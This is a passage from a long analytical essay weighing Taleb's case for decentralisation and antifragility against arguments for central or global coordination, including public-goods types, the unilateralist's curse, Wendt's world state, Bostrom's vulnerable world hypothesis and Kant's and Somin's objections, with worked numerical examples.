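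They would also change how regulators test banks. A regulator who asks what a bank would lose if shares fell by 15% should also ask about 10% and 20%. If the move from 15% to 20% adds more to the loss than the move from 15% to 10% removes, losses are accelerating and the bank has a hidden tail risk. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia ran into distress a few days after passing a stress test. Taleb and Douady compare their method to measuring a child with a faulty ruler, which gives the wrong height but still shows whether the child is growing. The method can miss a sudden failure outside the tested range. A bank whose losses rise in proportion up to 20% but which fails at 25% would pass, so they advise trying wider ranges.

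### Why antifragility needs two conditions

Something antifragile gains from variability. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, a blog post on Taleb's book, gives the example of paying \$1 for the right to buy oil at \$10 next year. If oil is equally likely to rise or fall by 20%, the buyer gains \$1 or loses \$1. If it is equally likely to rise or fall by 50%, the buyer gains \$4 or still loses only \$1. More variability makes the option better because its payoff is convex and its loss is limited.

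Taleb and Douady require antifragility to combine a gain from variability on the right with a limit on fragility in the left tail, so a single number cannot express it. The limit is needed because a large possible gain can come with a high risk of ruin. For example, someone who repeatedly stakes everything they own on a coin toss that triples it or loses it gains 50% per toss on average, but has only one chance in 1,024 of still having money after ten tosses.

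| Large losses possible | Large gains possible | Taleb and Douady's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Fragile | A porcelain cup |
| Yes | Yes | Fragile | Staking everything on a coin toss |
| No | No | Robust | An insured house |
| No | Yes | Antifragile | An option to buy oil |

Taleb and West add that antifragility holds only for one variable at a time and only over some range. Lifting 100 pounds once builds more muscle than lifting 50 pounds twice, but a heavy enough weight injures the lifter. Being strong also does not help against a drought. Anyone who calls a country antifragile therefore needs to say which shocks it gains from and how large they can be.

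### Suppressed volatility

Taleb applied these ideas to politics in "The Black Swan of Cairo", a 2011 *Foreign Affairs* article written with the political economist Mark Blyth during the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt. A black swan is Taleb's term for a rare event with large consequences that almost nobody foresaw. Taleb and Blyth argued that well-meaning governments suppress small fluctuations while larger risks build up out of sight. According to notes on the article in Farnam Street's *Suppressing Volatility*, they compared this to adding sand to a pile until it collapses. People then blame the last grain, just as commentators blamed the Arab uprisings on commodity prices when, in their view, they should have looked at the dictatorships. Taleb and Blyth also imagined a man who spends ten years in a sterile room and then takes a crowded subway train, which would probably kill him.

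The sand pile and the sterile room illustrate different processes. Sand accumulates while nothing seems to happen, as debts or grievances might, whereas the man in the sterile room loses the ability to cope with germs. A government could have either problem without the other, and the remedies differ, since paying off debts doesn't give a government practice in handling a crisis.

If the outcome is $-x^2$, less variability is better, and cutting the swing around 10 from 5 to 1 improves the average outcome from $-125$ to $-101$. A government that really removed fluctuations would be helping its people. To reach his conclusion, Taleb needs the further claim that governments mostly postpone small shocks and add them together, which does not follow from the mathematics.

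Taleb gave forest fires as an example in his interview with Global Observatory. Small fires burn off dead wood, so if rangers put out every one, the forest eventually has a fire that nobody can control. Suppose the damage from a fire is the square of its size. A fire of size 3 every year then does $3^2=9$ units of damage each time, or 90 over ten years. If rangers put out these fires and all the wood remains, a single fire of size 30 does 900. If they also clear dead wood, so that the fire in the tenth year has size 9, it does only 81. The break-even size is about 9.5, so suppression reduces total damage if the rangers clear more than about 68% of the dead wood.

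The same question applies to central banks. In a 2012 *Wall Street Journal* essay, reprinted in Farnam Street's *Five Rules to help you Learn to Love Volatility*, Taleb argues that Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve until 2006, encouraged hidden borrowing and a housing bubble by smoothing out the economy with cheap money. Taleb may be right about Greenspan, but a central bank that eased recessions while also limiting bank borrowing would be more like the rangers who clear the wood.

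### Size and fractal localism

Taleb also uses the stone and the pebbles to argue against large organisations. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale found that one of its employees, Jérôme Kerviel, had secretly built up an enormous position in shares. The bank hurriedly sold about \$70 billion of them, which by Taleb's account cost it about \$6 billion. He thinks a sale a tenth as large would have caused almost no loss, so ten small banks, each with a trader who had secretly built up a tenth of Kerviel's position, would together have lost almost nothing.

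This is true only if the ten banks discover their rogue traders at different times, as Taleb specifies. If all ten had to sell the same shares on the same morning, they would put the same \$70 billion on the market. Splitting a large unit into small ones reduces convex harm if the small ones do not act together. That condition can easily fail, as Haldane and May's example of banks that came to hold similar assets shows.

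Taleb cites the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, who found that cost overruns on bridges and tunnels grow with the size of the project. Roads do not show this pattern, because builders make them in short segments and correct errors along the way. So the size of each indivisible piece matters more than the size of the project. This is a useful reason for governments to divide their projects, but it does not show that governments should be small, since a national ministry can build a road in segments just as a county can.

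Taleb makes the most general version of the argument in a draft called *Principia Politica*, also circulated as *Scala Politica*. He contrasts people who treat politics as an engineering project designed from the top with those who treat it as an ecology that grows at many scales. He calls the second view fractal localism, because a fractal is a pattern with structure at every scale. Families form neighbourhoods, neighbourhoods form towns, and towns form regions and countries. Rules that work at one level may fail at the next, just as a shock proportional to body size harms an elephant more than a mouse. Fractal localism is close to what Ostrom and his co-authors called polycentric, though Taleb relies on scale and fragility, while they stressed contracts and ways of settling conflicts.

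Taleb's model country is Switzerland. *Taleb on Bottom-Up Government and Federalism* (Blackman, 2013) reproduces a passage from *Antifragile* in which he writes that Switzerland has no government and "is stable because it does not have one". He then qualifies this by saying that it lacks a *large* central government. Municipalities and near-sovereign regions called cantons make most decisions. He describes the result as a dictatorship from below by interfering neighbours who quarrel over water fountains. But the quarrels stay small and local, and he thinks that together they keep the country stable, just as a taxi driver's income varies from day to day but not much from year to year.

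The taxi comparison applies the variance formula to days instead of rulers, and it works because one bad day does not cause the next. Whether the cantons' troubles are equally independent is a factual question. Switzerland also has a federal constitution, a common army and currency, and transfers from richer cantons to poorer ones. Its success is therefore evidence for strong regions within a federation, but not for regions without one.

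### The five markers of a fragile state

Taleb and Treverton (2015), in *The Calm Before the Storm*, turned the theory into a checklist for countries. They advised forecasters to assess how well a country would withstand coups and crises instead of trying to predict them. They adapted the article from a US government-funded RAND Corporation report on risk methods, and Treverton was chairing the US National Intelligence Council when the article appeared.

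| Marker | Why it should make a state fragile | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised decisions | Mistakes affect the whole country, and plotters can seize power in one place | Greece, where colonels took over in 1967 |
| An undiversified economy | Losing one source of income can be ruinous | Botswana's reliance on diamonds |
| High debt and leverage | Losses accelerate as revenue falls | Dubai, which needed a bailout from Abu Dhabi |
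| Little political change | The same people stay in power, and institutions get no practice in correcting course | Saudi Arabia |
| No record of surviving large shocks | Nobody knows how strong the state is, and it has learned no lessons | Turkey |

Taleb and Treverton say that the markers compound, so a country with two of them is more than twice as endangered as a country with one. They also admit that no method can establish with high confidence that a country is stable, and present the markers as warning signs.

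The mathematics supports some markers better than others. Debt fits well, because a borrower whose revenue falls also loses the confidence of lenders, who then demand repayment. Reliance on one product also fits. Taleb and Treverton say a \$30 fall in the oil price hurts Saudi Arabia much more than twice as badly as a \$15 fall, which is the kind of accelerating loss that Taleb and Douady's test detects. Centralisation fits less well, because having one decision-maker does not in itself make a country's losses accelerate. A centralised state with no debt and many industries might respond less sharply to a fall in the oil price than a federation that depended on oil.

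The fifth marker combines two ideas, as Taleb and Treverton partly acknowledge. A country that survives a crisis may have learned from it, which would be antifragility, or the crisis may only have revealed that the country was already strong. Suppose 90% of countries are strong and have a 10% chance of collapsing in a crisis, while the rest are weak and have a 50% chance. Among the survivors of one crisis, 94% are strong, so the average risk of collapse in the next crisis falls from 14% to about 12% even though no country has changed. Taleb and Treverton suggest that South Korea, Thailand and others may have been antifragile because they did well after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. Showing this would require comparing them with similar countries that the crisis missed.

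### What Taleb leaves to a centre

Taleb's exceptions for the army and for an empire or union above the small units are larger than they first seem. The Phoenician trading cities he uses as models got along with empires by paying them protection money. In the *Wall Street Journal* essay, he also wants the state to get better at handling emergencies such as natural disasters, and would rather it rescued people than firms. He prefers a state that acts like emergency surgery to one that acts like constant medication.

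In all these tasks, a large group shares a shock that would otherwise fall on a few people, and the mathematics of convex harm strongly supports this sharing. Suppose harm is the square of the shock. If one region bears a shock of 10 alone, the harm is $10^2=100$. If ten regions share it equally, each bears a shock of 1, and the total harm is $10\times1^2=10$. Sharing among $n$ regions divides the total harm by $n$. Regions can share money, supplies and rescue crews, but not deaths. The king's adviser could also have saved the son by spreading the force of the stone over many people instead of cutting it into pebbles.

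Taleb and Douady classify an insured house as robust, assuming the insurer adds no risk of its own. A national treasury that pays for flood damage protects a region in the same way. Because harm grows faster than the size of the shock, the argument supports two policies that look opposite. One is to split large units so that no shock is large, and the other is to join small units so that none bears a shock alone.

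How much sharing helps depends on whether the regions suffer at the same time. Suppose each of ten regions has a one-in-ten chance each year of a shock of size 10.

| How the shocks arrive | Average yearly harm if each region bears its own | Average yearly harm if all share |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 100 | 19 |
| With a correlation of 0.3 | 100 | 43 |
| All at once | 100 | 100 |

Sharing never does worse here as long as harm can grow without limit. But if a shock of 10 ruins a region and nothing can hurt it further, its losses stop at 100. Sharing then reduces total harm for shocks up to about 32, while a larger shock does less total harm if one region takes it alone. A shock of 100, for example, would ruin all ten regions if they shared it. This gives Taleb a reason to separate units, but only against very large shocks, and only if the other regions can be kept out of them.

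### The premise that centres cause shocks

Taleb's argument for decentralisation therefore needs a further premise, that a central authority creates or enlarges shocks often enough to outweigh the benefit of sharing. The mathematics does not establish this. In the example of ten regions with independent shocks, sharing saves 81 units of harm a year. Suppose that in some years the central authority also makes a mistake, such as a disastrous national reform, that gives every region an additional shock of 10. Each mistake does 1,200 units of harm on average, because it hits all ten regions and adds to whatever else they are suffering. The central authority then does more harm than good if it makes such a mistake more than about once in fifteen years. If its mistakes are half as large, it can make them slightly less than once every four years and still do more good than harm.

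Taleb and Treverton claim that centralisation swaps many small troubles for a few large ones, and they offer several reasons to think that it causes the large ones. They think a strong centre makes coups easier. When colonels overthrew the Greek government in 1967, Italy had similar unrest, but its political and economic centres were so far apart that no single faction could seize them all. They also argue that repressing ethnic or religious minorities creates hidden grievances, as in Iraq under Saddam Hussein.

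Taleb and Treverton's most convincing argument is about coups, which would hardly exist without a centre to capture. Their argument from history is weaker. They observe that Pharaonic Egypt and Ming China thrived before tightening central control late in their existence, and conclude that centralisation explains the later failure. But rulers often centralise because they are already in trouble, in which case centralisation would come before the collapse without causing it. Taleb and Treverton also chose the examples themselves, so the examples show that centres can produce shocks but not how often they do.

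The premise also has to be true of centres in particular, but local governments also borrow too much and run disastrous projects, and private banks without a central planner produced many of the conditions for the 2007 crisis. Taleb would reply that a town's mistakes stay in the town. This is true of many mistakes, but in the interview he named nuclear weapons and the spread of disease as the dangers that can kill large numbers of people, and a town that mishandles a new virus can spread it to every other town.

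### When a system gains from the failure of its parts

Taleb's strongest reason for having many units is that the whole can benefit when some of them fail. He says that diners eat well because bad restaurants close, and that each plane crash makes later flights safer because investigators find the cause and remove it. But in passages from *Antifragile* quoted in Pearson's *Antifragile Summary and Book Notes* (2013), he says that one bank failure makes the next more likely, because banks are so closely connected.

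A group that tries many policies and copies the best one gains more when the results vary more, even though many of its members do badly at first. Suppose ten towns try different school policies, and the results vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best of the ten results is 1.54. If every town then adopts the best policy, they all gain about that much. If the standard deviation is 2, they gain about 3.08. In practice, part of the best town's result will be luck, which the others cannot copy. With one town, or ten towns that all choose the same policy, the expected gain is zero because there is nothing to choose between.

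Trial and error among towns works only if some towns survive the bad experiments, can see what happened, and are free to change course. It suits school policies, because a town with bad schools does not damage schools elsewhere, but not engineered viruses or nuclear war, where one failure could leave no survivors to learn from it. Taleb would presumably agree, since he makes small losses a condition of useful trial and error. Countries also fail more slowly and painfully than restaurants, and it matters who bears the losses.

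Taleb's example of air travel supports central authority more than he suggests. Airlines learn from each other's crashes, and the whole system becomes safer, largely because public investigators examine the wreckage and publish their findings, and regulators can make every airline fix the fault. An airline that had to pay for its own investigation would have good reason to keep the results from its competitors.

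### Formal work since 2012

Much of the recent mathematical work on antifragility concerns medicine rather than politics. Taleb and West study cancer treatment, where doctors usually give the largest dose a patient can tolerate at regular intervals. If each increase in dose has more effect than the last, giving 120% of a dose and then 80% could shrink a tumour more than two equal doses. Doctors can measure this response in the laboratory by giving cells different doses, so they can check the theory's prediction. The same kind of test isn't possible for governments, because nobody can expose a country to a series of different financial crises and compare the results.

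Ova's *Crisis without Collapse* comes closer to government. He groups shocks into kinds, such as bank panics, and assumes that each time a kind recurs, the chance that it destroys the economic system falls by at least a fixed proportion. Suppose the first panic has a 10% chance of destroying the system and the risk halves each time. The system then has about an 81% chance of surviving every panic, however many occur. If the risk stayed at 10%, the chance of surviving twenty panics would be about 12%.

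Ova's evidence is how quickly the US authorities responded to bank failures. The time from the start of the failures to a guarantee covering the whole system fell from 816 days in the early 1930s to 18 days in 2008 and 2 days in 2023. The system seems to have learned from shocks, but it did so through a central government that kept national rules from one panic to the next. Taleb could object that quick rescues encourage banks to take more risks, and Ova concedes part of this. He notes that banking crises in rich countries may each be less deadly, but have been more frequent since 1973 than in the decades before. He also considers his assumption about entirely new kinds of shock his riskiest, and names abrupt changes in the climate as the most likely exception.

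### Whether the concept is vague or circular

*On Nassim Taleb's Principia Politica* (2021), a review on a blog devoted to localism, criticises the draft for barely explaining what a "concave or convex response" is, although much of the argument depends on it. Taleb's paper with Douady gives exact definitions and a procedure that anyone can follow, but using them requires naming a source of stress, a breaking point and a range. Taleb and Douady note that one thing can be more fragile than another at one breaking point and less fragile at a different one. Statements such as "Switzerland is antifragile" leave out the stress, the breaking point and the range, so the precise version of the theory does not yet support them.

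Another worry is that the theory can explain any outcome. If a country survives a crisis, one can say that the crisis made it stronger, and if it collapses, one can say that it was always fragile. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten asked whether Taleb would have expected the world to become stronger if the US government had not rescued the insurer AIG in 2008. The question is unfair to Taleb, who says in the *Wall Street Journal* essay that every bank failure weakens the financial system as it now stands. His remedy is to reduce debt beforehand, so that firms can fail without bringing down others. His theory is also not circular when someone applies it before the event, as with the extra questions for banks.

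The charge has more force against the checklist for countries, because two careful people could apply its five markers to the same country and disagree. Taleb and Treverton say that political change is healthy only if it is moderate, like the gap between Britain's Labour and Conservative parties rather than the one between the Jacobins and royalists of revolutionary France. Yet they count Lebanon's fifteen years of civil war in its favour, because the war decentralised the state and balanced power between its religious groups. They also credit China for recovering from the Maoist period, but decide that the benefit has mostly worn off. They don't say how much turmoil is too much, or how to weigh a country's debts against its experience of crises.

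They did, however, publish ratings of some fifteen countries, from Italy at the safe end to Saudi Arabia, which they considered "an easy call" as a fragile state. These ratings can be checked against events, and not all have held up. Lebanon, which they had called robust so far, defaulted on its debt in 2020.

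## The theoretical case for central coordination

Taleb leaves armies to a central authority. Economists would explain this exception by calling defence a public good, which benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. Hayek's traders and Sah's managers mostly bear the consequences of their own choices, but when a state pays for a public good, most of the benefit goes to others, including states that paid nothing.

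Suppose each of 20 states can take some action, such as cutting air pollution, that costs it 10 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all of them act, each receives 20 and pays 10, so each is 10 better off. But whatever the others do, a state is 9 better off staying out, because acting costs it 10 and brings it a benefit of only 1. If the other 19 act, for example, it gains 19 by staying out and 10 by joining them. So no state acts, although all 20 would be better off if they all did.

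Better local knowledge would not help here, because every state already knows the consequences of its choice. A central authority that fined any state more than 9 for staying out would solve the problem, and no state would have to pay the fine. But the authority needs accurate figures. If the benefit is actually 0.4 per state, forcing everyone to act costs each state 10 for a return of 8. Hayek's problem then returns, because states that want to avoid the cost have a reason to understate their benefits.

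In this example, a treaty among any eleven of the states is stable and achieves 110 of the 200 units of possible gain. The eleven members gain 1 each, while the nine outsiders gain 11 each. If one member leaves, the other ten only break even and have no reason to continue, so a member who foresees this will stay. A treaty of fifteen is unstable because a member gains 5 by staying but 14 by leaving, since the other fourteen still profit by carrying on. The economist Scott Barrett made this point about environmental treaties in the 1990s.

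### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Contributions do not always add up in this way. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. The smallest contribution determines the level of a weakest-link good, such as the protection from a sea wall when each landowner maintains one stretch. The level of a best-shot good depends only on the largest contribution, as when one country deflects an asteroid.

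Suppose acting still costs 10 and the full good is worth 20 to each state. The weakest-link good requires all twenty states to act, and the best-shot good requires only one. If nobody acts, every state gets 0.

| Type of good | A state's gain if all act | If it alone acts | If it alone stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 10 | −9 | 19 |
| Weakest-link | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Best-shot | 10 | 10 | 20 |

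With a weakest-link good, each state does best by doing whatever the others do, so it is stable for all of them to act or for none to act. States therefore need assurance that the others will act more than they need the threat of punishment. With a best-shot good, any state would act if no other did, but each would prefer that another state did it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted that free riding would be least common with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods, and they found this pattern in their experiments.

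The need for a common authority therefore depends on the type of good. The case for an authority that can compel countries to act is strongest for summed goods such as a stable climate. One rich country might supply a best-shot good alone, so an authority would mainly help to share the cost. For goods close to the weakest-link type, *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that countries can design self-enforcing arrangements that leave everyone better off. Barrett applied these types to world problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) and added agreements to refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons, and agreements on common standards.

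Weakest-link goods are harder to supply in practice than the table suggests. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* shows that when participants don't know one another's costs, even the best voluntary outcome is inefficient. Carlsson, Ek and Lange's *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which a group had to reach a target without knowing exactly where it lay. The uncertainty did the most damage under the weakest-link rule, because the others could not make up for one person's low contribution.

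Some states may also be unable to afford their contribution. Punishing them would achieve little, but the other nineteen states in the example could cover a poor state's whole contribution by paying about 0.53 each. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link task of this kind, because the virus could return from any country that still had it.

### When one failure is enough

Even willing states make mistakes. Suppose each of 20 states has a laboratory that stores a dangerous virus, and each laboratory has a 5% chance of letting it escape over some period, independently of the others. The chance that none of them lets it escape is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. The chance that all of them do is $0.05^{20}$, or about one in $10^{26}$.

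If a single escape would start a pandemic, what matters is the 64% chance that at least one state fails. The tiny chance that all twenty fail matters when one success is enough, for example if the states keep copies of the same seed collection and the world needs only one copy to survive. The next table compares twenty independent states with a single body that runs everything and has a 5% chance of failing everywhere at once.

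| What the world needs | When it fails | Twenty independent states | One body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit to succeed | At least one unit fails | 64% | 5% |
| At least half to succeed | More than half fail | About 1 in 2 billion | 5% |
| One unit to succeed | All units fail | About 1 in $10^{26}$ | 5% |

Independent errors, a major source of stability in Sah's argument, raise the chance of at least one escape in the first row. If the twenty states always made the same mistakes at the same time, that chance would be only 5%.

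The first row understates the risk under a single body, however, because a world authority would still have laboratories in twenty places, where accidents could happen independently. To bring the overall risk down to 5%, it would have to cut each laboratory's risk from 5% to about 0.26%. It could instead close nineteen of the laboratories, whereas separate states might each refuse to close their own. Inspectors with no power to govern could also achieve much of this reduction in risk. If they caught nine in ten failures in time, the risk of at least one escape would fall from 64% to 9.5%.

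### The unilateralist's curse

The states in this example agree that an escape would be bad. A similar problem arises when states want the same thing but disagree about how to achieve it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that each of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide the risks are too great, but one thinks the benefits are greater and goes ahead, so the most optimistic nation decides for everyone.

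In their model, a project has a true value $V^*$ for the common good. Each of $N$ agents estimates this value with a random, independent error and acts if its own estimate is positive. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, the probability that one agent approves a harmful project is $p=1-F(-V^*)$, and the probability that at least one does is

$$P=1-(1-p)^N=1-F(-V^*)^N.$$

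The weakest-link formula applies here too. If $V^*$ is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has a 16% chance of approving the project. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty, even though the model assumes no agent is selfish, reckless or biased.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner who imported about a dozen European rabbits in 1859. Many other people could have imported wild rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

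The curse is an extreme form of Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, in which either of two managers could approve a project alone. Agents can counter it by deciding jointly, which doesn't require a ruler. If five agents vote, a majority approves the harmful project 3% of the time, compared with 16% if one of them decides for all and 58% if each can act alone. Agents who cannot consult one another can instead require a higher estimated value before acting. When the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

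A vote works only if the losers accept it. Bostrom and colleagues propose a moral norm of deferring to the group, and discuss a nation that wants to vote on a project but intends to go ahead whatever the result. An authority that could stop that nation would make the vote binding, but the nation might then see less reason to take part.

Central bodies can have the opposite problem. If any member can block a proposal, the most pessimistic one decides. Suppose the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, who each hold a veto, consider a proposal worth +1, and each has an independent 16% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The chance that at least one blocks it is 58%. Real vetoes also reflect national interests, which the model leaves out. A world body that requires unanimity may therefore do too little because one member's misjudgement can decide the outcome, as it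 can when uncoordinated states do too much.

The best objection to the unilateralist's curse is that progress has often come from people whose contemporaries disapproved of them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures, and that past societies were so deferential that the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. The objection is weaker for acts that nobody can undo, such as the release of rabbits in Australia, than for mistakes that can be corrected, such as a bad scientific theory.

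### Hobbes and the scale of security

Political philosophers came to the idea of a common authority by thinking about violence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes Dante's medieval treatise on the need for a world monarch. Hobbes argued for a strong central authority because even a weak person can kill a strong one, so everyone is in danger.

Hobbes did not apply his argument for a sovereign to relations between states, because a state is much harder to kill than a person. Wendt's *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003) describes a challenge to that distinction from the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who argues that more destructive weapons increase the scale on which people need to organise their security. Gunpowder and artillery helped large European states absorb smaller ones, and nuclear missiles can now destroy any state in a single attack. The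 Streit Council's *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (2022) also extends Hobbes's reasoning to the whole world.

Wendt gives two reasons why fear alone might not produce a world state. First, under nuclear deterrence an attacker can expect to die in the retaliation, so governments may prefer a tense stand-off to giving up their independence. Second, Hobbes explained why people should obey an existing ruler, but not how to create one. Each state would have to hand over its weapons before it could rely on the new authority, and the authority's own soldiers would need somebody to protect them from one another.

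In *Bounding Power* (2007), Deudney argues that an all-powerful government is as dangerous as anarchy, and that states can instead restrain one another by dividing powers and controlling weapons jointly. His main historical model is the United States between 1787 and 1861, when the states formed a union but kept their own militias and much of their independence. This arrangement was close to a polycentric order and lasted more than seventy years, but it ended in the Civil War, which killed more Americans than any other war.

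### Whether a world state would last

Wendt makes the boldest claim about the long run, which is that the world is heading for a single state and that every other arrangement is unstable. He follows the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel in thinking that people want recognition, meaning that others accept them as having rights and a legitimate standing. Anarchy lets states seek recognition through war, and it also pushes them to develop deadlier weapons, so war becomes steadily less tolerable. He describes five stages:

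1. A system of states that accept no limits on how they treat one another.
2. A society of states that recognise each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. A world society whose members settle disputes peacefully but have no duty to defend one another.
4. Collective security, in which each state treats an attack on any other as an attack on itself, but can still withdraw.
5. A world state, which can enforce these duties.

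He guesses that the last stage will arrive within 100 to 200 years. The world state he describes is compatible with a good deal of decentralised governance. It would have a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, but countries could keep control of their culture, economy and local politics, and even have national armies under a common command. He thinks a completed European Union, extended to the whole globe, would qualify.

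Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt's argument neglects human choice and yet depends on it. People have to demand recognition and leaders have to grant it, and if they can refuse, the result is not inevitable. The theory is also hard to test. Wendt allows for temporary reversals but says that history will eventually move forward again, so no single setback could count against the theory.

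Another objection is that a world state would end war between states only by turning it into civil war. No conflict within a single world state would count as international, so the absence of international wars would not show how many people were dying. Wendt accepts that a world empire that denied its subjects equal standing would break up, because they would fight to leave. He thinks a state that recognised all its members as equals would not give them that reason to leave. It would also have the power to prevent secession, though he admits that force has not held every existing state together.

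In 1945 most people lived in empires that denied them full recognition, and many of them then fought for independence. Wendt takes this as support for the idea that recognition drives history. But large political units also broke into smaller ones in the process, and the evidence doesn't show that equal treatment would have kept the empires together. On durability, Wendt argues only that nothing inside a world state would necessarily bring it down.

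### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. His 2006 essay gives a dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a set of self-enforcing global norms as examples.

Bostrom made his main argument for stronger global authority later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs turned out to need several kilograms of material that is hard to make. Bostrom argues that if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery, many cities would have been destroyed, because a few people among millions would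 want to use it.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

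- **Limited capacity for preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that are illegal and that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- **Limited capacity for global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake.
- **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

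Bostrom describes several ways a black ball could cause damage, and they call for different remedies. If nuclear bombs were easy to make, preventing their use would be a weakest-link problem in which any one person could cause a disaster, so the remedy would be policing. If striking first in a nuclear war were safe and profitable, the danger would come from a few governments, and only an authority above them could remove the temptation to strike. A much worse form of global warming would be a summed problem, with millions of polluters each doing slight damage. Central authority would not help if a physics experiment unexpectedly destroyed the planet, because even a perfectly coordinated world would have gone ahead with it.

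He concludes that only very effective policing combined with strong global governance could protect the world in general. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would look for suspicious behaviour and alert human officers. He estimates that this would cost about \$140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

A centralised system for preventing catastrophic attacks would have to work almost perfectly. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. That would be at least 8,000 people today. If 8,000 people each made an attempt and one success was enough, a system that stopped 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts would still have a 55% chance of failing.

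In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković adds that oppressive surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to stop. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The novel illustrates his claim but is not evidence for it. He prefers mapping dangerous technologies in advance and working against totalitarian movements, and presents these proposals as additions to Bostrom's.

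This effect could matter most in a world that had adopted Bostrom's surveillance system. If the system misses one attempt in 10,000, doubling the number of attempts from 8,000 to 16,000 raises the probability that at least one gets through from 55% to 80%. Without the system, the effect should be small. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would then cut the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows within several powers of ten how many destructive people it would take to cause a catastrophe. Doubling the residual should add about as little.

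Bostrom himself warns that even an unused surveillance system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever took power. He suggests designing it so that several independent parties must agree before it operates, but does not say how likely that is to work. He also warns that better policing inside countries could make war between them worse, as the modern state's power to tax and conscript has done. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question and gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. He would start with narrower measures, such as closer oversight of biological laboratories.

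However, he doubts that the world can wait for a clear warning. Governments need years to build institutions and negotiate treaties, but a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

### A tyranny without an exit

Immanuel Kant thought separate states, even with the danger of war, were better than one power that absorbed the rest. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that "a soulless despotism" then "finally deteriorates into anarchy".

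Scholars disagree about how widely this objection applies. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), takes Kant to be worried about a world state imposed by force. On that reading, a voluntary federation escapes the objection. Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, argues that Kant feared any single world state because its citizens would be so far from the decisions that they would lose interest in public debate, which Kant saw as the main check on rulers. The ruler would also have no rivals, whereas a king with rivals needs wealth to defend himself and so has to leave his subjects enough freedom to trade and, in time, to educate themselves.

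Wendt replies that large democracies already cope with distance through representation and local government. He also points out that sovereign states use violence against foreigners without answering to them, which he thinks is despotic too. This is a fair point about justice, but it doesn't address Kant's point about competition.

Ilya Somin, a law professor who favours free trade and nearly open borders, develops that point in an essay for the Cato Institute. People can escape a bad government by moving, and he thinks they choose more carefully when they move than when they vote, because one vote almost never decides an election. He concedes that a world government might allow freer movement between its regions, but people would have nowhere to go to escape its own laws.

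Somin's greatest fear is permanent dictatorship. If a democratic world government has a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, its chance of becoming one within a century is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. (Somin gives 37%, the chance that it doesn't happen.) If 200 separate states each had the same yearly risk, some would almost certainly become dictatorships, but they would be very unlikely to all do so at once.

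The calculation leaves out the chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy again. If that chance is 5% a year, a state with these odds is a dictatorship one-sixth of the time in the long run, whether it is a world state or a small country. If the chance is only 0.1% a year, the share rises to 91%. So the argument depends on how much rivals help bring dictatorships down. Somin notes that foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany and that the example of the West helped end communism in Eastern Europe. But foreign powers have also kept dictators in office, as both sides did in the Cold War. Somin puts the chance that a world government would become totalitarian within a century or two at far below 50%, but thinks the outcome would be bad enough to outweigh the low odds.

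Somin also denies that the world needs such a government. He argues that a few major powers, which produce most greenhouse gases and have most of the world's banks, could deal with climate change and financial crises by agreement. The example of the twenty states partly supports him, since eleven of them could gain by acting without the rest. But a weakest-link good requires every country to contribute, so an agreement among five powers would not stop a virus from escaping in a sixth country.

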